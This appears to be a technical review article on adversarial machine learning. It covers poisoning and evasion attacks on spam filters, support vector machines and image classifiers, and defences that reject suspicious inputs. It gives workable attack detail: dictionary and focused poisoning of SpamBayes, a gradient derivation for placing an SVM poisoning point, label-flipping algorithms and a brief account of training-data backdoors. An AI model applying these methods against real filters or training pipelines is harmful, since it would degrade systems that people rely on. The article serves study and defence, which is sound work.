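# Poisoning and evasion attacks on machine learning classifiers, and defences that reject suspicious inputs

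## Classifiers, the two kinds of attack and the option to reject

A classifier is a program, trained on labelled examples, that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to spam or legitimate mail, or a scanned digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. An attacker can try to make it fail by tampering with the examples it learns from (poisoning) or with an input it receives after training (evasion). Researchers study both under the name of adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued an official taxonomy of the field, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. One family of defences gives the classifier a reject option, which lets it return no class. This idea predates the attacks and comes from work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters, where worn type and electrical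 noise caused problems.

### How a classifier is fitted

A classifier works on features, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the input. The features of an email might record which words from a dictionary it contains, and those of an image are often the brightness of each pixel. A training set pairs many such lists with their correct classes, called labels. As Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, many classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The scores divide the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class, and the decision boundary between two neighbouring classes is the set of points where their scores tie for highest.

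Fitting means choosing the classifier's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to make the loss small. The loss measures how badly the scores match the labels. A common choice for a classifier that outputs probabilities is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct class. A *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a *p* of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats. An attacker can instead compute the slopes with respect to the pixels of an image, to find which pixels to brighten or darken to raise the loss. Developers estimate how well the finished classifier will do on new inputs by using a test set kept out of training.

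The simplest model in what follows is the linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total:

*f*(**x**) = **w** · **x** + *b*

A linear spam filter might give the word "prize" a weight of 2 and the word "minutes" a weight of −1.5, with a constant of −1. An email that contains "prize" but not "minutes" scores 1 and counts as spam. If the email also contains "minutes", it scores −0.5 and passes. A linear model's decision boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and each feature moves the score in the same direction for every input.

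A support vector machine (SVM) also separates two classes with a boundary, but it picks the boundary with the widest possible margin on either side, usually allowing some training points to violate the margin at a price. Only the training points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it runs. An SVM can stay linear, or it can bend its boundary by replacing the product **w** · **x** with a sum of similarities to the support vectors:

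*f*(**x**) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ *y*ᵢ *k*(**x**, **x**ᵢ) + *b*

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of support vector **x**ᵢ, *α*ᵢ is a weight found in training and *k* is the kernel. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is *k*(**x**, **z**) = exp(−*γ*‖**x** − **z**‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart. With *γ* = 1, two points at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.37, and two points at distance 3 have a similarity of about 0.0001. Far from every support vector, the sum is therefore close to zero and the score is close to the constant *b*, whereas a linear score can grow without limit. Designers of rejecting classifiers adopted the RBF kernel because of this difference. For more than two classes, developers commonly train one SVM per class to separate that class from the rest.

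A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers a layer computes from an input are called that layer's representation of the input. Early representations of an image tend to record edges and textures, while later ones record whole parts of objects. The last layer converts its scores into probabilities that sum to one. Developers can also remove the final layers of a trained network and fit an SVM to the representation from a late layer, using its numbers as features. Deep neural rejection, a defence from 2019, fits SVMs to the representations from several layers.

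Most image experiments use small, standard datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. CAPTCHAs are puzzles, often distorted letters or grids of photographs, that websites use to keep out automated programs.

### Poisoning and evasion

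A poisoning attack adds or alters training data, so that training produces a worse classifier than clean data would have. An evasion attack happens after training and alters an input without changing the classifier. Miller and colleagues illustrate both with early work on attacks against spam filters. Spammers can evade a filter by padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail. They can also poison it by sending legitimate-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The filter labels these messages as spam, retrains on them and comes to associate ordinary words with spam.

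An evasion attack produces an adversarial example. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, define this as an input crafted to fool a well-trained model while people cannot tell it from natural data. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), their history of the field, early contributors Biggio and Roli dispute a common reading of such definitions, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that works. That change shows how sensitive a classifier is, but Biggio and Roli hold that security tests should assume an attacker who makes the largest change allowed, since an actual attacker has every reason to do so and obtain a confident error. The difference matters for classifiers that reject, because a barely successful attack leaves the input close to the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure and the input is easiest to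 reject.

### Aims, knowledge and budgets

An attacker may want the classifier to make any error, or one particular error. For example, the attacker may alter a stop sign so that it is classified as anything else, or specifically as a speed limit sign. Many papers call the second kind of attack targeted, though Biggio and Roli reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users. Poisoning can also create a backdoor. The attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern or a pair of glasses on a face, all labelled with the class the attacker wants. The trained classifier then behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, so ordinary accuracy measurements do not reveal the backdoor. Miller and colleagues note that a backdoor that lowered accuracy would be self-defeating, because the drop could expose it.

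Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four and can compute gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, he sees only the labels or scores that the classifier returns to his queries. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of model but not the training data or the parameters. He collects similar data, trains a substitute, attacks the substitute and sends the result to the real classifier, where it often works too. Researchers call this property transferability, and it makes secrecy a weak protection. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about how the classifier was trained. For example, anyone who attacks a program that recognises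 animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

In an evasion attack, the perturbation budget *ε* is the largest change allowed between the original input **x** and the altered input **x′**, as measured by a chosen norm. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixels. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, which can be scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An L∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.3, which is an L2 change of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or shift all 784 by about 0.036. Interpreting *ε* therefore requires knowing the norm and the pixel scale, and the same value in two papers may describe quite different attacks.

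The corresponding limit for poisoning is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. If 30 of 1,000 training emails are planted, the rate is 3%. Miller and colleagues add that the strength of poisoning also depends on how far each planted example departs from natural data, and that stronger attacks of either kind may be easier to detect. Because strength varies, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, starting from zero. The curves for two classifiers can cross, because the one that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy sooner as the attack gets stronger.

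### Attacks designed around the defence

Because a defence changes what the attacker has to beat, it should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at defeating it. Biggio and Roli give a cautionary example from the detection of malicious PDF files. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a detector built on an RBF SVM, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this result to the model's nonlinearity, but Biggio and Roli attribute it to the use of an attack suited to linear classifiers. Later attacks that followed the gradient of the nonlinear model evaded detectors of this type.

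*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports the same pattern among defences for neural networks: most designers had tested their defences only against existing attacks, and most of the defences proved ineffective once somebody wrote an attack that took them into account. Miller and colleagues accept that such attacks have broken many defences, but they doubt the harshest tests' assumption that the attacker knows the details of a separate detector running beside the classifier. They argue that this is less plausible than knowing the classifier itself, which an attacker may well come to do. Their argument may hold for a while for a particular company's system, but it is a poor basis for judging a published method, whose workings anyone can read. In any case, accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack can lower it.

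### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. He assigned weights in advance to the consequences of the machine's decisions and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The computer vision bibliography VisionBib, in its section *General Character Recognition Issues*, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. In 1970, Chow gave a general account of the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

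The rule that bears his name takes a few lines to derive. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error 1 and a rejection *c*. For a given input, write *p*ₖ for the probability that class *k* is the right one. A classifier that answers *k* is wrong with probability 1 − *p*ₖ, so its expected cost is also 1 − *p*ₖ, and the cheapest answer is the most probable class, with expected cost 1 − *p*ₘₐₓ. Rejecting costs *c* whatever the input. Rejection is thus the cheaper choice when 1 − *p*ₘₐₓ > *c*, that is, when

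*p*ₘₐₓ < 1 − *c*

Suppose the rejection cost *c* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. If an input has class probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the expected error cost is 0.3, which is more than the rejection cost, so the classifier should reject it. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the expected error cost is only 0.1, so the classifier should answer. When the larger probability is exactly 0.8, the two costs are equal. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) chooses rejection in that case and restricts *c* to values below 0.5. With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so a classifier with a higher rejection cost would never reject.

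Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on whether the top probability exceeds a threshold. With *c* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Any score that puts inputs on the correct side of the threshold will therefore work. In practice, designers choose a score and a rejection threshold *θ*, and the classifier rejects inputs that score below *θ*. They seldom know *c*, but Chow's 1957 paper offered an alternative, which is to fix the rejection rate and minimise errors subject to it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute the scores of a held-out set of ordinary inputs and set *θ* at the percentile that matches the share one is prepared to reject. For a false rejection rate of 10%, *θ* is set at the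 tenth percentile.

Chow's rule is optimal when the true class probabilities are known, but a fitted classifier only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. An attack is worse than random error because the attacker chooses the input, and a maximum-confidence attack chooses it to make the estimated probability of a wrong class high. If the network assigns a wrong class a probability of 0.99 for an altered image, the image passes a threshold of 0.8.

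### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection applies when the classifier cannot settle the class, often because the classes overlap, as with a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike anything in the training set, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit reader. The two need different methods. The digit reader's ten probabilities must sum to one even for the shoe, and it could give the digit 8 a probability of 0.95. Chow's rule would then accept the shoe, whereas a model of where the training data lie would reject it.

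Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples under novelty, along with faulty sensors and data that drift over time. One reason, according to Biggio and Roli, is that large parts of the feature space contain hardly any training points. Training can assign these blind spots to any class with almost no effect on the loss, so an attacker can exploit them. Rejecting inputs that lie far from the training data blocks this kind of attack. It does not help when the representation of an altered image lies among those of genuine examples of the wrong class, because no rule applied to that representation can then tell the two apart. The value of most rejecting defences depends on how close an attacker can get to that position with only small changes to the input, which has to be tested by experiment.

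The rejector is the part that decides whether to refuse an input. Hendrickx and colleagues describe separate rejectors, which screen inputs before they reach the classifier; dependent rejectors, which examine the classifier's output or inner workings; and integrated rejectors, in which a single model can either classify an input or reject it. A separate rejector can go in front of an existing classifier without retraining it, but designers mostly use one to catch novel inputs, since it has no access to the classifier's uncertainty. An integrated model learns to classify and reject together, but needs a purpose-built training method.

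### Counting rejections

Evaluators have to decide how to score a rejection, since it is neither a right answer nor a wrong one. In a NIST test of systems that read handwritten letters, entrants could flag characters as rejected. NIST counted these characters as neither correct nor incorrect and plotted error rate against rejection rate. For ordinary use, Hendrickx and colleagues recommend a similar pair of figures, accuracy on the accepted inputs and coverage (the share of inputs the classifier accepts). Researchers who study adversarial examples commonly count a rejection as a failure when the input is clean and as a success when an attacker has altered it.

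| 100 images | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88 | 2 | 10 | 88% accuracy |
| Attacked | 15 | 25 | 60 | 75% robust accuracy |

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still handled correctly under attack within the budget. Here it is (15 + 60) / 100, or 75%, because the 60 rejected inputs count as handled correctly. The figures change considerably if only accepted inputs are counted. The classifier accepts 90 of the 100 clean images, a coverage of 90%, and is right on 88 of them, or 97.8%. It accepts 40 of the attacked images and is right on 15 of them, or 37.5%, which is half the robust accuracy in the table. A classifier that rejected every input would have a robust accuracy of 100% and a clean accuracy of zero, so robust accuracy means little without the false rejection rate, which is 10% here.

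Counting a rejected attack as a success for the defence also assumes that rejection does no harm. Rejection is the right outcome for a face-recognition lock, and Miller and colleagues consider it essential in any system that authenticates people. But if a car's classifier rejects an image of a stop sign, the car must still either brake or keep going. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption may be content with the 60 rejections.

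## 2004 to 2012: poisoning spam filters and support vector machines

Spammers keep changing their wording, so an organisation that filters its mail has to retrain the filter regularly, for example every week on all the mail its users received. Anyone who can email those users can then add to the training set. Most earlier attacks on spam filters had relied on evasion, but in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tried to poison the training set of SpamBayes, a free filter that Tony Meyer and Brendon Whateley described in 2004 and that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times.

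### How SpamBayes adds up evidence from words

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and computes a spam score for every token from counts in the training set. Write *N*(spam) and *N*(legit) for the numbers of spam and legitimate emails, and *n*(spam) and *n*(legit) for the numbers of each that contain the word *w*. The raw score is

*P*(*w*) = *N*(legit) *n*(spam) / [*N*(legit) *n*(spam) + *N*(spam) *n*(legit)]

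If the training set is half spam, this is simply the share of the emails containing the word that are spam. A word that has turned up in only two emails is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a default value *p*₀:

*f*(*w*) = [*s* *p*₀ + *n* *P*(*w*)] / (*s* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training emails that contain the word, and *s* is the weight given to the default, measured in emails.

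To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, at most 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It pools these *m* tokens with Fisher's method, a statistical test for combining independent pieces of evidence:

*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2, where *H* = 1 − *χ*²(−2 Σ log *f*(*w*))

Here *χ*² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom, and *S* is the same expression as *H* with 1 − *f*(*w*) in place of *f*(*w*). When nearly all the token scores are close to 1, *H* is close to 1 and *S* is close to 0, so the email's score *I* is close to 1. By default, the filter passes an email if its score is 0.15 or less, marks it as spam if its score is above 0.9, and labels it "unsure" if its score is in between.

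The unsure label is a reject option, and it makes errors harder to count. Nelson and colleagues consider marking a legitimate email unsure nearly as harmful as marking it spam. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, where the user has to look for them. If every message is marked unsure, the filter saves the user no time.

### The dictionary attack

The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, so that retraining raises the spam scores of those words and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write the body of each email but not its header, and that every attack email is labelled "spam" in the training set. That label is correct because the emails are unwanted, so the attack works even if a careful person labels the training set by hand.

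Adding a word to an attack email does not change the filter's score for any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email that contains it. Every extra word therefore either helps the attacker or has no effect, so the ideal attack email contains every possible token, which an attacker can approximate with a dictionary.

The attack does most damage to the scores of names and jargon, because few of the original training emails contain them. Suppose a filter with *s* = 1 and *p*₀ = 0.5 is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a client's surname appears in five of the legitimate emails and none of the spam. Training on 101 attack emails that contain the surname raises its score from 0.08 to 0.95. If the attack emails also contain a common word that appears in 500 legitimate emails and ten spam emails, that word's score rises only from 0.02 to 0.18.

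Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 based on mail from the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. With 101 attack emails, a poisoning rate of 1%, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the dictionary version because it included slang and common misspellings.

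*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reports a breakdown by label for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 emails, again with 1% poisoning, or roughly ten attack emails. The "every token" attack is the ideal one, which a researcher can simulate but a spammer could not send.

| Attack | Legitimate mail delivered | Marked as spam | Marked unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0% | 2.5% |
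| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 83% | 12% |

The poisoned filters still caught between 98% and 100% of real spam, but they also blocked mail people wanted. A spammer benefits when users lose patience and switch the filter off.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that counting messages understates the size of the attack. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the Usenet attack emails held about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text the filter learned from. A check on message length would detect this. Nelson and colleagues reply that an attacker could adjust the emails to get past such checks, but they did not test this.

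A narrower version, the focused attack, aims to block one expected email. For example, a contractor who wants to block a competitor's bid might send the victim spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. In a test on 20 target emails and a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words and sent 300 messages changed the classification of 60% of the targets. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of the words in the attack rise sharply, while those of the target's other words fall only slightly.

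### Reject On Negative Impact

The same group proposed a training-data filter called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). To test a new training message, the defender trains one classifier on a small sample of existing mail and another on the same sample plus the message, then compares their accuracy on a quiz set of emails with known labels. The defender repeats this with several samples and leaves the message out of the training set if it lowers accuracy too much on average.

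In the first trial, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 20 messages at a time and tested it on sets of 50. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly delivered legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack email with no false alarms.

Barreno and colleagues ran a larger version with samples of 100 training and 100 quiz messages. They set the cut-off at three standard deviations below the median effect of a set of ordinary emails. RONI again rejected every dictionary email, all of which lay more than five standard deviations from the median. It also rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. On clean data this lowered the share of legitimate mail delivered from 97% to 95%, but it raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, perhaps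 because training on some ordinary spam makes the filter less accurate.

RONI did poorly against focused attacks. It removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. When the attacker knew all the words, the attack blocked every target email without RONI and 79% of them with it. The quiz set consists of mail that has already arrived, so it may contain nothing like the future email under attack. An attack message that causes the filter to misclassify only that email therefore passes the test.

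The defence has other drawbacks. Training took about a hundred times as long in these experiments, because the defender must retrain several classifiers for every message. Correctly labelled spam of a new kind might fail the test because it looks unlike the spam already on file. RONI also relies on a trustworthy initial training set, from which it draws its samples and its cut-off. From 2016, researchers returned to training-data filters and to the question of which datasets can resist poisoning at all.

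Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned messages in and adjusting the filter's two thresholds instead. They reasoned that the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so it preserves their order. The adjusted filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, but even at a poisoning rate of 1%, it used its reject option on almost all spam, marking it as unsure rather than identifying it as spam.

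### How far one point can move a mean

The underlying weakness is easy to see in a nearest-mean classifier, which is simpler than SpamBayes. It stores the average of each class and assigns an input to the class whose average is closer. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with ten training points at −1 in the negative class and ten at +1 in the positive class. The means are −1 and +1, so the decision threshold is halfway between them, at 0.

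An attacker now plants points at +10 and labels them negative.

| Planted points | Mean of the negative class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | (−10 + 10) / 11 = 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (−10 + 20) / 12 = 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 | (−10 + 30) / 13 = 1.54 | means in the wrong order |

With two planted points, the classifier still gets all 20 original points right, but the threshold has moved to 0.92, close to the positive class at +1. If new positive inputs are normally distributed around +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 43% fall below the threshold and are classified as negative. The third planted point moves the negative mean above the positive mean. The ten original negative points are then closer to the positive mean, so the classifier gets them all wrong.

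One observation can move an average any distance. A single point beyond +21 would reverse the means, so only the range of values the system accepts limits the attacker. Barreno and colleagues connect this to robust statistics, which measures an estimate's robustness by its breakdown point, the share of bad data at which an attacker can move it anywhere. The median does not break down until half the data is bad. If the classifier used medians, nine planted points at +10 would leave the threshold at 0.

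SpamBayes has a related weakness. A word's raw score is essentially a proportion, an average of zeros and ones, so no single email can contribute an extreme value. But when a surname has appeared in only five genuine emails, 101 planted emails containing it outweigh them.

### Poisoning a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that an attacker can calculate where to place a training point so that it seriously harms the classifier. The attack works even though only the support vectors affect the boundary and training caps the weight of each one, which would seem to offer better protection.

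The attack consists of one optimisation inside another. In the inner problem, the defender trains an SVM on the clean training set plus one attack point **x**ₐ, which has a fixed wrong label *y*ₐ. Training minimises

½‖**w**‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ *f*(**x**ᵢ))

The first term favours a wide margin. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and grows steadily as the point moves the wrong way. The constant *C* sets the price of violations. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the **x**ₐ that makes the resulting SVM as bad as possible on a separate validation set of inputs **x**ₖ:

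maximise over **x**ₐ: *L*(**x**ₐ) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − *y*ₖ *f*(**x**ₖ))

The function *f* in this sum is the output of the inner problem, so it changes whenever **x**ₐ does. An image with 784 pixels has too many possible positions for the attacker to try each one and retrain. The attacker instead needs the slope of *L*, which requires predicting how the trained SVM will change when the attack point moves slightly.

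The conditions that an optimal SVM satisfies make this prediction possible. Write *Q*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *k*(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ) for the kernel values with the labels multiplied in, and *g*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ *f*(**x**ᵢ) − 1 for the distance, in units of score, by which a point clears the margin. At the optimum, each training point is in one of three states:

- beyond the margin, with *g*ᵢ > 0 and weight *α*ᵢ = 0;
- exactly on the margin, with *g*ᵢ = 0 and a weight between 0 and *C*;
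- inside the margin or misclassified, with *g*ᵢ < 0 and *α*ᵢ = *C*.

In addition, the weights balance between the classes, so that Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *α*ᵢ = 0.

Now let **x**ₐ move by a tiny amount, small enough that no point changes state. Weights fixed at 0 or *C* stay there. Only the weights of the points on the margin and the constant *b* can adjust, and they have to do so in a way that keeps those points on the margin and the classes in balance. With the subscript *m* for the points on the margin and ∂ for the rate of change as **x**ₐ moves along one feature, these requirements are

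**Q**ₘₘ ∂**α** + **y**ₘ ∂*b* = −*α*ₐ ∂**Q**ₘₐ

**y**ₘᵀ ∂**α** = 0

This is an ordinary system of linear equations. Setting **v** = **Q**ₘₘ⁻¹ **y**ₘ and *ζ* = **y**ₘᵀ **v**, its solution is

∂*b* = −(*α*ₐ / *ζ*) **v**ᵀ ∂**Q**ₘₐ

∂**α** = −*α*ₐ **Q**ₘₘ⁻¹ ∂**Q**ₘₐ − **v** ∂*b*

The slope of the attacker's objective follows, with the sum running over the validation points that have a positive loss:

∂*L* = −Σₖ (**Q**ₖₘ ∂**α** + *α*ₐ ∂*Q*ₖₐ + *y*ₖ ∂*b*)

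The three terms in brackets are the effect of the new weights on the margin points, the direct effect of the attack point, and the effect of the shifted constant. The published formula omits the leading minus sign that the definition of the loss requires, so an attacker who used it as printed would improve the classifier.

The attack uses gradient ascent. The attacker copies a training point from the class he wants to harm, gives it the other class's label and adds it to the training set. He computes the slope for every feature, moves the point a small fixed distance in the steepest direction, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising by more than a set amount. The steps have to be small because the prediction fails once a point changes state. The starting point also matters, because the search stalls if the attack point drifts beyond the margin on the side that matches its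 label. Its weight *α*ₐ then drops to zero, and every term in the slope contains *α*ₐ, directly or through ∂**α** and ∂*b*. The loss can also have several peaks, and the search may stop at a minor one.

### Linear and RBF kernels

The position of the attack point enters the slope only through derivatives of the kernel, so the same method works for curved boundaries. For a linear kernel, the derivative of *k*(**x**ᵢ, **x**ₐ) with respect to **x**ₐ is simply **x**ᵢ. For the RBF kernel it is

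2*γ* *k*(**x**ᵢ, **x**ₐ) (**x**ᵢ − **x**ₐ)

Earlier attacks on kernel methods found harmful points only in the transformed space where the kernel measures similarity, so the attacker had no actual image or email to submit. Biggio and colleagues changed the input itself, for example by adjusting the brightness of each pixel.

In their two-dimensional test, the two kernels behaved differently. Each class was a cloud of 25 training points, centred 1.5 units to the left or right of the origin. With a linear kernel, the loss kept rising as the attack point moved outwards, and the search stopped only at the corner of the box that bounded it. This matches the nearest-mean example, because the cap *C* limits a point's weight but the point's product with another input still grows with distance. With the RBF kernel, a remote point has little influence, and the search settled on a peak inside the box.

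### One planted digit

To test on real data, Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits: 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set had 500. They measured the final error on MNIST's separate test images.

In the displayed runs, one attack image raised the test error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. At the first step of each run, before any optimisation, the mislabelled copy raised the error much less, so most of the increase came from the choice of position. During optimisation, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 grew rounder like that of an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that suggested a 0.

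These figures describe cases favourable to the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) reports that each single-point result was the best of five attempts from different starting images. An attacker who knows the training data can make such attempts in private, so the best result is a fair estimate of the worst case, but it overstates the effect of a typical point. When the experimenters averaged over random training sets and added attack points one after another without restarts, the error rose steadily and reached the same 15% to 20% only at poisoning rates of at least 4% to 6%. The results also varied widely between runs. With only 100 training images, one point is 1% of the data, and neither publication tests the attack on a large training set.

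The attack assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the complete training set, and can collect further data of the same kind for validation. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training set generally unrealistic and present their result as a worst case. They suggest that an attacker could plan the attack using similar data, but leave that experiment to later work. The attacker must also control the label of the point he adds to the training set. A spam filter that relies on its users' judgements would not give him that control. The finished images look ambiguous enough to confuse a person, but nobody tested whether human labellers would choose the label he needs. To attack an email filter, he would also have to turn the optimal feature values back into a message that someone could send.

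As a possible remedy, Biggio, Corona and colleagues propose a loss that levels off, so that no single point can have much influence, however wrong it appears. This makes training harder, with many local solutions instead of one best answer.

### Changing only the labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes some of the labels but not the inputs. This threat arises naturally when many strangers label the data, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) asked which labels an attacker should change to do the most harm within a fixed budget.

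This is again one optimisation inside another. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label *i* and 0 if not, so the new label is *y*ᵢ(1 − 2*z*ᵢ). He chooses the flips that maximise the test loss of an SVM trained on the altered labels, subject to Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *z*ᵢ ≤ *B*, where *c*ᵢ is the cost of flipping label *i* and *B* is the budget. Labels cannot change gradually, so he cannot follow a gradient as in the previous attack. He also cannot simply pick the most harmful flips one at a time, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore how much harm the others do. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

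Their algorithm, ALFA, solves an easier problem instead. It looks for a set of labels that the original SVM fits badly but a newly trained SVM can fit well. An SVM that fits such labels will tend to do badly on the true ones. ALFA duplicates every training point with the opposite label and gives the two copies fractional weights that add up to one. It then alternates between two standard steps, training an SVM on the weighted points and shifting the weights within the budget towards labels that the new SVM fits better than the original did. After five to ten rounds the weights settle, and the attacker flips the labels whose reversed copies have the greatest weight. For 300 training points this took about three seconds.

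Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with random label flips and with a simple rule that first flips the labels of the points furthest from the boundary. They used ten public datasets, and the table gives results for four of them, with 200 training points each. Each figure is the percentage of labels the attacker had to flip to raise the SVM's error to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, furthest | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, furthest | RBF, ALFA |
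|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

Against RBF SVMs, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. Against linear SVMs at this training size, the furthest-first rule needed fewer flips than ALFA on four datasets and the same number on a fifth, and on dna even random flipping needed fewer. Xiao and colleagues' own results therefore contradict their claim that ALFA also needed the fewest flips against linear SVMs.

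On all ten datasets, ALFA also needed fewer flips to ruin the more flexible RBF SVM than the linear one. The RBF kernel limits the influence of a distant outlier, but a flipped label belongs to a genuine input, in a region where new inputs will also fall. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the kernel spreading the points thinly over an infinite-dimensional space, where one changed label can shift the boundary considerably. More data helped the RBF models. On a9a, the share of labels that ALFA had to flip rose from 7.7% with 100 training points to 14.1% with 300, whereas for linear models the share stayed roughly constant.

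Label flips chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random ones. In a small artificial test with 100 training points, flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error of an RBF SVM, while 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised it from 3.2% to 32.4%. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) had proposed an SVM with a corrected kernel matrix to withstand wrong labels. Xiao and colleagues adapted ALFA to attack this SVM, which withstood random flips but was still badly degraded by the chosen ones.

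## 2004 to 2019: evasion, from spam filters to image classifiers

A spammer who cannot influence a filter's training can still rewrite messages to get past it. Biggio and Roli trace the first adversarial examples to studies of this tactic in 2004 and 2005, almost a decade before researchers found them for deep image classifiers. The filters in those studies were linear, and a well-known later explanation of why deep networks misclassify adversarial examples relies on similar arithmetic.

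### Good-word attacks

In 2004 the usual statistical spam filter was naive Bayes. It treats the words in a message as separate pieces of evidence, so the log odds that the message is spam are a sum:

log [*P*(spam) / *P*(legit)] + Σᵢ log [*P*(*x*ᵢ | spam) / *P*(*x*ᵢ | legit)]
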